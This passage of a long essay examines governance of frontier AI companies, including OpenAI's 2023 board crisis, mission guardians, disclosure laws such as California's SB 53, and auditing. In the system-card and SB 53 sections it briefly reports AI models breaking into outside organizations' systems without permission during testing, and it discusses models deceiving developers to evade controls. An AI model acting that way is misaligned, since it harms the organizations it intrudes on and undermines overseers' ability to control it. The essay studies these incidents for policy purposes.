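Suppose the company in their pollution model is worth $100 if it stays clean, or $150 if it turns dirty and does $60 of damage to other people. A bidder who plans to make it dirty offers $130 for the whole company and will buy any shares that holders want to sell. A shareholder with 1 percent of the stock can sell for $1.30. If she refuses, her shares will still be worth only $1, because the new owner would find ways to keep the extra profit. She counts each dollar of damage to others as a 90-cent loss of her own, which is enough to make her vote for the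 clean method.

If a shareholder's sale alone decided the takeover, she would weigh $54 of damage against a gain of 30 cents and refuse. But in a company with many shareholders, her chance of deciding it may be one in a thousand. The expected damage is then only 5.4 cents, less than her gain, so she sells. If enough others reason the same way, the bidder wins, even though all of them would have voted against the dirty method. In a vote, she gains from the dirty method only if it passes, so a small chance of deciding the result reduces her expected gain and the expected damage in the same proportion.

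Managers who expect such a bid and want to keep their jobs may make the company dirty themselves. Hart and Zingales also thought that many directors wrongly believed the law required them to maximize the share price, which would cause drift even without a bidder. The remedies they considered, such as special voting shares or a board like a charitable foundation's, all take power away from ordinary shareholders.

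OpenAI had already done that, and no bidder could have bought control of its board. Roberto Tallarita nevertheless applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, published in December 2023, two weeks after the crisis. He pointed out that these companies need enormous investments and expected even creative structures to "struggle to tame the profit motive."

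### Employees and suppliers with stock

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the power of ordinary shareholders when they should have guarded against superstakeholders, such as employees and suppliers who own stock.

An employee on a fixed salary has reason to be cautious, because she may lose her job if a gamble fails and gets the same pay if it succeeds. A supplier who expects payment in cash has similar reason for caution. Stock gives both a share of the gains. Skilled AI researchers also have little to fear from failure, since other companies would hire them at once.

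Superstakeholders also have more leverage than ordinary shareholders. When an investor sells her shares, someone else buys them and the company carries on, but a company that loses its engineers or servers may have to stop work. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI seems to have been cloud computing credits, and Altman told an interviewer months before the crisis that OpenAI could barely function if Microsoft cut it off.

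The staff had an unusually large sum at risk that November. Thrive Capital led a purchase of employees' shares, which closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly triple the $29 billion valuation at the previous sale. After the dismissal, outside investors were backing away from buying employees' stock, and some considered valuing it at zero.

The evidence that the staff revolted to protect their money is mixed. Campbell gave a different motive. Sutskever owned about $4 billion of vested shares when he helped to dismiss Altman, according to unsealed trial evidence described in *Highlights musk v altman openai* on techyes.pages.dev. He was willing to risk that fortune on Friday, though he had changed sides by Monday. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* presents its own account of the crisis as speculation.

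The crisis was also an extreme case, because the employees stood to lose the full value of their stock. In the invented example of an early release, waiting cost shareholders about 1.7 percent of the company's value, or roughly $48,000 for an employee with $2.8 million of stock. Employees who would resign to save $2.8 million might well accept losing $48,000. This would fit Kolter's testimony that his committee met no pushback when it requested delays. Superstakeholders probably influence ordinary decisions more through habit and argument than through threats to leave. If most employees own stock, someone will usually argue for releasing a model.

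### Ice cream in Israel

When Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave mission guardians power over the new subsidiary, as Fried and Reiter describe in detail. The deal created an independent eleven-seat board. Nine members chose their own successors, and Unilever filled the other two seats. The board had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity". Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

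For two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open.

The open break came over Israel. Avi Zinger's company had held a license to make and sell the ice cream there since the late 1980s, and also sold it in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license at the end of 2022, because selling in the occupied territories conflicted with its values. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement," but the independent directors publicly disowned that promise. Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location, so ending sales in the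 territories probably meant leaving Israel too.

At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the stock. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value, but it had also just published disappointing results, so it is unclear how much of the fall the boycott caused.

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving Zinger permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued Unilever, reached a settlement and then sued again in 2024. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent imposed a nine-year term limit, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new parent's code of conduct. In early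 2026 the former directors were asking a court to let them challenge these changes.

### Guardians who do too much

The usual worry about mission guardians is that they will do too little, because investors, founders and staff will pressure them into giving way. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians can also do too much. Nobody can dismiss them for poor judgment. Their pay can't be tied to success either, because a mission such as benefiting humanity has no agreed measure. They may therefore make rash decisions that hurt investors and set back their own cause, a danger Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk."

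On this reading, the directors of Ben & Jerry's wanted to stop selling its ice cream in Israel, but their actions ensured that it would be sold there indefinitely. OpenAI's directors wanted a more careful company, but they nearly wiped out its investors. Altman then returned, most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati later founded competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that investors are safer with something like Anthropic's Failsafe. They also warn regulators that guardians at one or two companies will do little good if rivals pick up the projects those companies abandon. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

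They do not expect OpenAI to have another such crisis soon, because its directors are new and holding the company back would achieve less now that rivals have caught up and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They worry more about the long run, because nobody who designed the Ben & Jerry's board in 2000 could have foreseen its dispute with Unilever over Israel.

Two failures are too few to estimate how often such arrangements fail. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's lasted about 21 years before the open break and OpenAI's lasted between four and five, an average of about 13. If the chance of failure were the same every year, a 95 percent confidence interval for the average time to failure would run from about five years to about a century. The years without an open break are also evidence. If the directors' account of the Waterbury plant is right, guardians protected the plant's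 neighbors without ruining anyone.

The damage is also less clear than the label suggests. OpenAI's investors faced a real danger, but the share sale valuing the company at $80 billion went ahead three months later, and the company has since been valued at more than ten times as much. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and a safety-minded researcher who starts a rival has not necessarily made AI more dangerous. Ben & Jerry's directors won some concessions in their settlement with Unilever, which promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and later $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. Fried and Reiter describe this as using the power to obstruct to extract money for favored causes. Someone who shared the directors' aims could call it progress if Unilever paid, but the directors' 2024 suit alleged that it had not kept its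 promises.

Fried and Reiter concede that OpenAI's directors may have acted for reasons other than safety, perhaps dislike of Altman. The testimony about honesty supports a third possibility, that the directors were trying to regain a board's ordinary ability to supervise its chief executive. If so, OpenAI is a poor example of directors who took their mission too far.

A more basic problem is that both decisions turned out badly because other people defeated them. Unilever could hand the Israeli business to Zinger because it controlled operations, and OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave. If Altman's dismissal had held, it might have made OpenAI safer or ruined it, and we cannot tell which from its reversal. In both cases, the guardians had enough power to start a fight but too little to win it. Giving investors a kill switch would discourage such fights by making the guardians more certain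 to lose. Giving the guardians more power, or fewer but clearer powers, might also prevent them.

This does not excuse OpenAI's directors. Competent guardians must know the limits of their power, and these directors took on their largest investor and almost their entire staff with a few minutes' warning and one sentence of explanation. But their fault was poor preparation rather than too much zeal. A kill switch would not make directors better prepared, and the investors and employees got their way within five days in 2023 without one.

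### What would make a decision hold

A cash reserve would give a board time to defy investors. If a developer spends $2 billion a month more than it earns, $12 billion would last six months, long enough to hire new managers and perhaps find other backers. A foundation whose wealth is mostly stock in the developer has no such reserve, because the stock's price will fall when the board most needs to sell.

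*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses two kinds of debt that could raise money on better terms. The company does not have to repay the first kind if it meets its social goals. The second kind turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission, which shrinks everyone else's share of the company. Both would make superstakeholders pay for drift, but few investors want to lend on such terms, and AI developers need far more money than those few are likely to offer.

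A company could also pay its staff in cash, but rivals offering stock would tempt them away. The chapter suggests stock awards that grow when the company meets safety goals and shrink after accidents. Such awards usually cover three years, but some dangers take longer to appear. Somebody also has to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted from the mission could set itself easy targets, so the chapter suggests using an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Trust instead. It may be simpler to let employees sell shares early and often, because those who have already sold most of their stock have less reason to fear a board that puts safety first.

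None of this would have been enough in 2023 if the staff trusted Altman more than they trusted the directors. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup." The directors said almost nothing in reply. Murati's story about the safety review became public two and a half years later. If employees had heard it that weekend, some of the 700 might not have signed. A board may have legal reasons to keep its evidence private, but its staff then have little reason to defend the decision.

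Using several suppliers of computing power, as Anthropic does, makes it harder for any one of them to shut a developer down. This would have been of limited help to OpenAI's board in 2023, because Microsoft's most effective move was to offer jobs to the staff, not to threaten to cut off computing power. A second large supplier could also have hired them. Developers could ask suppliers to promise not to recruit their employees, but such agreements can break antitrust law and would limit the freedom of people who had done nothing wrong.

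Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent that weekend assuring investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. TIME reported that one of his reasons was that the directors chosen by the Trust also owe duties to stockholders. Those duties make the directors more reluctant to dismiss an executive suddenly, but would not help them prevail if they did. Directors who dismissed Dario Amodei would still need the staff to keep working, and the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust.

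Smaller decisions are easier for a board to enforce. When a committee delays one model by a month, employees do not have to choose between two leaders, and few would leave over it. A board that has used such powers regularly will also know better whom it can rely on before it attempts something larger.

Toner and McCauley themselves wrote, in a 2024 article that TIME quoted, that self-regulation would be unenforceable without outside oversight, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives." If a law banned a dangerous project at every developer, the ban would still apply to OpenAI staff who moved to Microsoft, which a decision by OpenAI's board would not.

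## What companies must or choose to disclose

A ban on dangerous projects works only if someone outside the companies can find out about them. Governments often stop short of a ban and instead require a company to publish certain facts, leaving customers, investors or neighbors to respond. Disclosure requirements are easier to write than detailed rules for how the company must behave, and easier for legislators to agree on.

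### From a published fact to better conduct

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, describe the "action cycle" that disclosure laws rely on. A company publishes a fact. Someone sees it, understands it and acts differently, for instance by buying from a competitor. The company notices the lost business, works out the reason and improves. If any step fails, the law achieves little. The parents in Bovens's example could read a bad report on their child's school but could not act on it, because they had no other school to choose.

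Companies sometimes improve their behavior because they have to disclose it. When American law made chemical companies disclose their toxic pollution, some cut it before the press and public had responded. But a company can improve a published number without improving what it is supposed to measure. For example, hospitals that must report some aspects of patient safety may discourage high-risk patients, or neglect dangers they do not have to report.

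Weil and his co-authors advise governments to use tools other than disclosure when nobody agrees on how to measure a danger, or when officials cannot explain it clearly. Both conditions hold for the worst risks from AI. Disclosure has nevertheless become the main thing American states legally require of frontier developers, so how well it has worked elsewhere matters.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

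In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later county supervisors voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had visited these kitchens for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Cities within the county adopted the grade-card rule on different dates, apparently for bureaucratic reasons, so the study could compare restaurants under different rules at the same time. Hygiene scores rose by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. The fall in admissions was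 important because scores might have risen only because inspectors became more generous once a low grade could drive customers away.

Nearly thirty jurisdictions around the world then adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that people cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the debates it identified. Ho and his co-authors had believed the finding until they planned an experiment in Seattle and found that hospital admissions varied too much from year to year to reveal an effect of that size. They then reanalyzed Los Angeles, using 26 years of admissions data instead of five.

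One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state before the grades were introduced. As it subsided, between 1995 and 1999, hospital admissions fell by about 17 percent both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading. The original statistical method, applied to this comparison, would have attributed a 24 percent drop to the grade cards, because it assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses had followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In fact, foodborne illnesses were falling there while other digestive illnesses were rising.

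Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply of the same title, said that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California. They suggested that the rule might also have made restaurants cleaner in neighboring counties. That is possible, but admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, so the outbreak is the better explanation. Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on scores and revenue. Customers probably did respond to the cards, but without the illness result we can't tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more lenient inspectors.

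The place and format of a disclosure matter too. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on Yelp, a review site, reduced customers' interest in low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9 percent, and a restaurant that had received one alert became less likely to receive another. This fits the conclusion of *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) that information changes conduct when both its users and the companies that publish it make it part of their everyday decisions.

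Voluntary disclosure can be incomplete, although in theory a government might not need to require it. If restaurants with an A post their grades, customers will assume that any restaurant without a posted grade has a B at best. Restaurants with a B then gain by posting theirs, and so on until only the worst don't post. But Maricopa County, Arizona, made grades voluntary in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a grade online.

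### Injuries in mines

Diners who avoid a dirty kitchen protect themselves, but many of the people an AI model might harm are not its customers. The more useful comparison is therefore with a disclosure that benefits people other than its readers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mostly a law about banks, requires public companies that own mines to list their safety citations and injuries in the reports they file for investors. They must also promptly file a notice when an inspector issues an imminent danger order, which signals an especially serious breach.

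All these safety records were already on the federal mine safety agency's website, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, could isolate the effect of putting them in front of investors. They compared mines whose owners had to include the records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. The requirement reduced citations by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. It also reduced productivity by 0.9 percent, which suggests that the companies made a real and slightly costly change.

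Investors seem to have reacted to these disclosures. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company had to announce an imminent danger order in a filing as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The typical share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. But *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found that the market did not react to coal companies' mandatory safety reports. If that is right, some of the improvement may have begun inside the companies, because an executive who has to approve a list of injuries every three months may start asking how they happened.

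In both Los Angeles and the mines, government inspectors produced much of the information, the law set its format, and readers could compare companies. Injuries and citations are also common enough to count. Catastrophes are so rare that AI developers with terrible safeguards and those with excellent ones may both report none for years. Disclosure about AI therefore has to cover tests, near misses and precautions, which are harder to compare.

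### System cards, frameworks and risk reports

The most detailed document developers publish is the system card, a report that accompanies a new model. It typically describes how the model performed on tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. It may also describe signs of deception in the model and the safeguards the company added. A safety framework is more general and sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a certain threshold. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which assess the dangers from its models together instead of one release at a time.

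System cards can run to hundreds of pages, so few customers will read them. In practice, their readers are researchers, journalists, officials and other developers, who can explain them to everyone else. Rivals may be the quickest to act on a disclosure. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered real organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search then, though it might have done so eventually anyway.

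The OpenAI incident also exposes a gap in system cards. A company normally publishes a card when it releases a model, but these models were still in internal training and testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A company cannot disclose a problem it has not recognized, so how well disclosure rules work depends on how hard companies look for problems. The rules may even discourage testing, because a developer that runs fewer tests has fewer bad results to report.

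### A score for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, computing power and labor; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 36 cover its use and effects. A company earns one point for each question on which it publishes enough information.

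The researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves. For six companies that did not, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the information with some help from an AI agent. Companies could then discuss and clarify their scores.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
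| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The average Index score fell by 17 points in 2025, partly because the researchers had replaced many of the questions, made others harder, and added four companies that all scored below the average. Much of the rise in 2024 came from new facts that companies published in the reports they wrote for the Index. Some of the 2025 decline did reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much energy and computing power it used for training, but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier.

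Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. They disclosed more about their tests of abilities and risks, but often too little for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or was trained on the answer. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that xAI shared nothing about its data, the risks of its models or its efforts to reduce those risks.

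A high score does not show that a company behaves well, because the Index awards points for disclosure. A developer that discloses that it underpays its workers still earns the point. The Index also gives disclosure of the water used in training the same weight as disclosure of an outside evaluation of a model's risks. IBM, which does not compete to build the most capable models, scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history.

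Still, the pattern of scores suggests that incentives affect disclosure. The companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the rest, perhaps because a bank or hospital can insist on answers before it signs a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, the action cycle pushes them to disclose only enough to avoid embarrassment.

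### Late and missing reports

When publication is voluntary, a company can delay or skip it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published a model card, its shorter version of a system card, on April 16. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking an international pledge on safety, while Google said it was keeping its commitments. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and its model card on August 20.

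A model card that arrives six weeks late can still inform researchers, but it can't influence the decision to release the model. By then, millions of people may be using the model, and reporters have moved on to the next one. OpenAI's reason for publishing no card could have been sound, since a weaker model adds little danger, but the company itself decided which of its models counted as frontier models.

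California has since made some of these reports compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). The act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. Every three months, they must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which partly closes the gap that system cards leave. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and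 protects employees who report certain dangers.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the ways of causing harm that count, including expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

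*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares California's SB 53 with similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers less time to report an incident.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main public document | Safety framework, with a report on each new frontier model | Safety framework |
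| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek it | The attorney general | The attorney general |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Without an injury, a developer must report an incident mainly when a model deceives the developer to evade its controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they entered Hugging Face's systems, so whether the law covered that incident depends on how one reads the part about deception. Under mining law, inspectors cite dangerous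 conditions before anyone gets hurt, which provides more useful warnings.

The public also will not see the incident reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary each year. Anonymity protects sensitive details but prevents readers from comparing developers the way the restaurant cards let diners compare restaurants. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance far beyond the state.

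### Eight minutes of revenue

The first public dispute about compliance came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside government, said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 in releasing its latest Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI had promised to publish assessments of certain risks, including loss of control, and had not done so. This allegation was not an official finding, but the group could make it only because OpenAI had published its promise.

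California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a month later that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. In November he sued. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports an accusation that the company made deceptive safety claims. Companies can leave important facts out of their published reports, so somebody needs the power to demand those facts, as Bonta did with the subpoena.

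SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for companies of this size. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, or a little over an hour of operating profit at the company's adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. In the invented example, early release was worth $15.5 billion to shareholders after allowing for the risk, so if the developer had to hide a risk assessment to release the model early, its shareholders would gain 15,500 times the maximum fine.

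A violation can cost much more than the fine. If news of a misleading system card lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 percent, its shareholders would lose about $15 billion, based on the company's value when it listed. Customers might leave, and officials might look harder at the company's other statements. These reactions are uncertain and depend on somebody discovering the violation. A large fine would still be useful when the news is too technical for investors to care about.

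### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's share sale made it subject to a much older system of disclosure. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to publish a prospectus, and it lets buyers sue over material falsehoods and omissions. The threat of lawsuits is supposed to deter such misstatements. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy. Once listed, the company must also file regular reports.

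The public learned a good deal about who controls Anthropic from this process, which finally made public the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Three years of voluntary disclosure had not provided this much detail. The cover also refers buyers to a separate section on risks from the company's governance.

The prospectus was less informative about catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz, a commentator who considers the danger very serious, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, mostly as an ordinary business problem. He thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The filing was far more specific about money. He reported from it that the company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power.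 The filing also described AI that helps build better AI as central to the business, which people outside the company have reason to know even if they don't buy shares.

A prospectus that describes the risk of extinction in bland language is not necessarily deceptive. Lawyers draft a prospectus to warn buyers about the ways they might lose money, and buyers can lose everything in many ways short of extinction. The law requires a prospectus to disclose material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. To judge whether an event that may never happen is material, courts weigh how likely it is and how much it would affect the company.

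This test leaves out most of what matters to everyone else. In the invented example, the chance of disaster lowers the expected value of the shares by only half a percent, which many investors would readily accept. If the company then discovered that the disaster would do $40 trillion of harm instead of $20 trillion, the expected harm to society would double, but the shareholders' expected loss would stay the same because their shares would become worthless either way. Once a disaster is large enough to destroy the company, further information about its size has no financial value to someone who owns only that company's stock.

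Diversified investors would care about the difference, but the usual test asks about an investor in this company.

Congress required companies to report every imminent danger order at their mines, whether or not the order would matter to the share price. It could likewise require listed AI developers to report each serious escape or failed safeguard. The mining study gives some reason to expect results even if the facts are already public elsewhere. Anthropic's outside investors cannot replace its board, so they would have to act by selling their shares, but its employees and founders own a lot of stock and would notice if the price fell.

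This would not cover every developer. OpenAI has no public shareholders to inform. Alphabet, Google's parent, is so large that an incident at Google DeepMind could be immaterial to its investors, although the same incident would matter to investors in a smaller company.

### What secrecy protects

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of how a company guards a model's weights could help a thief. A list of the questions on which a model gave useful advice about a pathogen could guide someone seeking that advice. If a company reveals a training method that cost it billions to find, rivals can copy it cheaply, which weakens the reward for finding it and may speed up the race between developers.

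Glassman's *California's SB 53* explains that the law lets developers remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity or national security from what they publish. They must say why and keep the removed text for at least five years. An official who suspects abuse of this exception can then ask to see what a company left out. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes a similar approach in the Index's 2023 edition, where a company could earn the point on some questions by justifying why it didn't disclose the information.

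These reasons don't account for everything companies withhold. Training data is among the subjects they disclose least, and secrecy about it protects them from legal claims as well as from competitors, since authors can't ask for payment if they can't find out whether a developer used their books. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. The danger of misuse also doesn't explain why a developer would withhold broad statistics on how people use its products.

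A company can also limit who sees sensitive facts. For example, it can give the details of a biological test to a government laboratory or an outside evaluator and publish only the conclusion. The public then has to trust whoever saw the details.

### Publishing who decides

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with information that is easier to release, by having every developer publicly answer three questions. Who inside the company can stop a project, and who is accountable for letting it continue? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

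The proposal calls for a named person, a date, a number, and evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop, to keep public relations departments from answering with generalities. A developer might write, for example, that its head of security has been able to halt any AI agent since March, has challenged forty decisions and changed six, and tested the halt in June while outsiders watched. If nobody has ever used this power, the company should say so.

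It would also publish a map of who holds each power and who can override them, and a public summary of its important decisions. It would keep the names of employees who objected confidential. It would also report how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review with contents fixed in advance.

The proposal is appealing because a company could adopt it next week without slowing down or explaining how its models work. It would also reduce Bovens's problem of many hands. If a model caused a disaster after several researchers had objected, the public would know who had heard the objections and gone ahead.

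Naming people would not be enough to make them careful. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a record makes people explain themselves but does not hold them to account unless it has consequences. A named executive could also become a scapegoat for a decision the whole company wanted, or refuse reasonable risks to protect her reputation. They would therefore judge her by what she knew and how she handled warnings, not by the outcome. That seems fair, but an angry public may not do the same after a disaster.

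The proposal's claim that a developer would give away nothing useful to its rivals is also a little too strong. The time needed to build a model hints at the computing power and methods behind it, and the Index found companies especially secretive about computing power. A developer worried about this could publish only the ratio of checking time to building time. If checking took half as long as building for one model and a fifth as long for the next, readers would have reason to ask why, but competitors would still not know how long either model took to build.

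## Who checks what the companies say

A developer that published how long it spent checking each model would still be assessing its own work. The employees who compiled the figure would depend on the company for their pay, and many would own its stock. They could make the company look more careful without lying, for instance by counting a quick look as a check. In the invented example of an early release, lowering the estimated chance of disaster from 0.5 percent to 0.09 percent would bring the model under the 0.1 percent limit suggested earlier. An outsider could not tell whether the lower figure came from better evidence or wishful thinking.

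Careful companies also suffer when no one checks their claims, because readers who cannot tell an honest estimate from a convenient one will discount both. That is one reason many American companies paid outside auditors to check their accounts before federal law required it in the 1930s.

A checker is useful only if it is free to report findings the company dislikes. That depends on who picks it, who pays it, what it may see and what it may publish. Enron, an energy trader that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged Enron's accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The act also created a board to inspect auditors' work and requires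 a listed company's independent directors, rather than its managers, to hire the auditor, although the company still pays.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measured their emissions and reported the readings to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a different one if it disliked the results.

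*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which researchers worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. A second team revisited some plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

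Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants they audited also cut emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much plants typically differ. The worst polluters, whom the regulator was most likely to punish, accounted for most of the reduction.

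Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully on plants that had not chosen them. The false reports therefore came mainly from the auditors' incentives, not from a shortage of honest auditors. The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and supervised all at the same time, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. A regulator could also penalize plants based on the reports. Without that power, accurate readings might have done little to reduce air pollution.

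### An auditor on the staff

Large companies also employ internal auditors, who test whether the company's controls work and report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. Banks and listed companies routinely have them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) proposed how AI developers could set up internal audit. They found little evidence that anyone was checking these companies' controls as a whole, since most outside reviews covered particular abilities or safeguards of a model.

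Their auditors would work at three levels. For the model, they would test whether an evaluation of dangerous abilities measures what it should, or whether filters block harmful answers. For the surrounding systems, they would ask whether anyone could steal the weights and whether an alarm would reach someone able to respond. For governance, they would check whether the right people approved a release and what they knew when they did.

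Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, and its findings go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing governance is cheaper and its findings last longer, but it can miss technical failures. In 2017 attackers stole data from Equifax, an American credit bureau, through a known flaw it had left unpatched. The company had written policies for handling security incidents, and an auditor who read only those would have missed the flaw.

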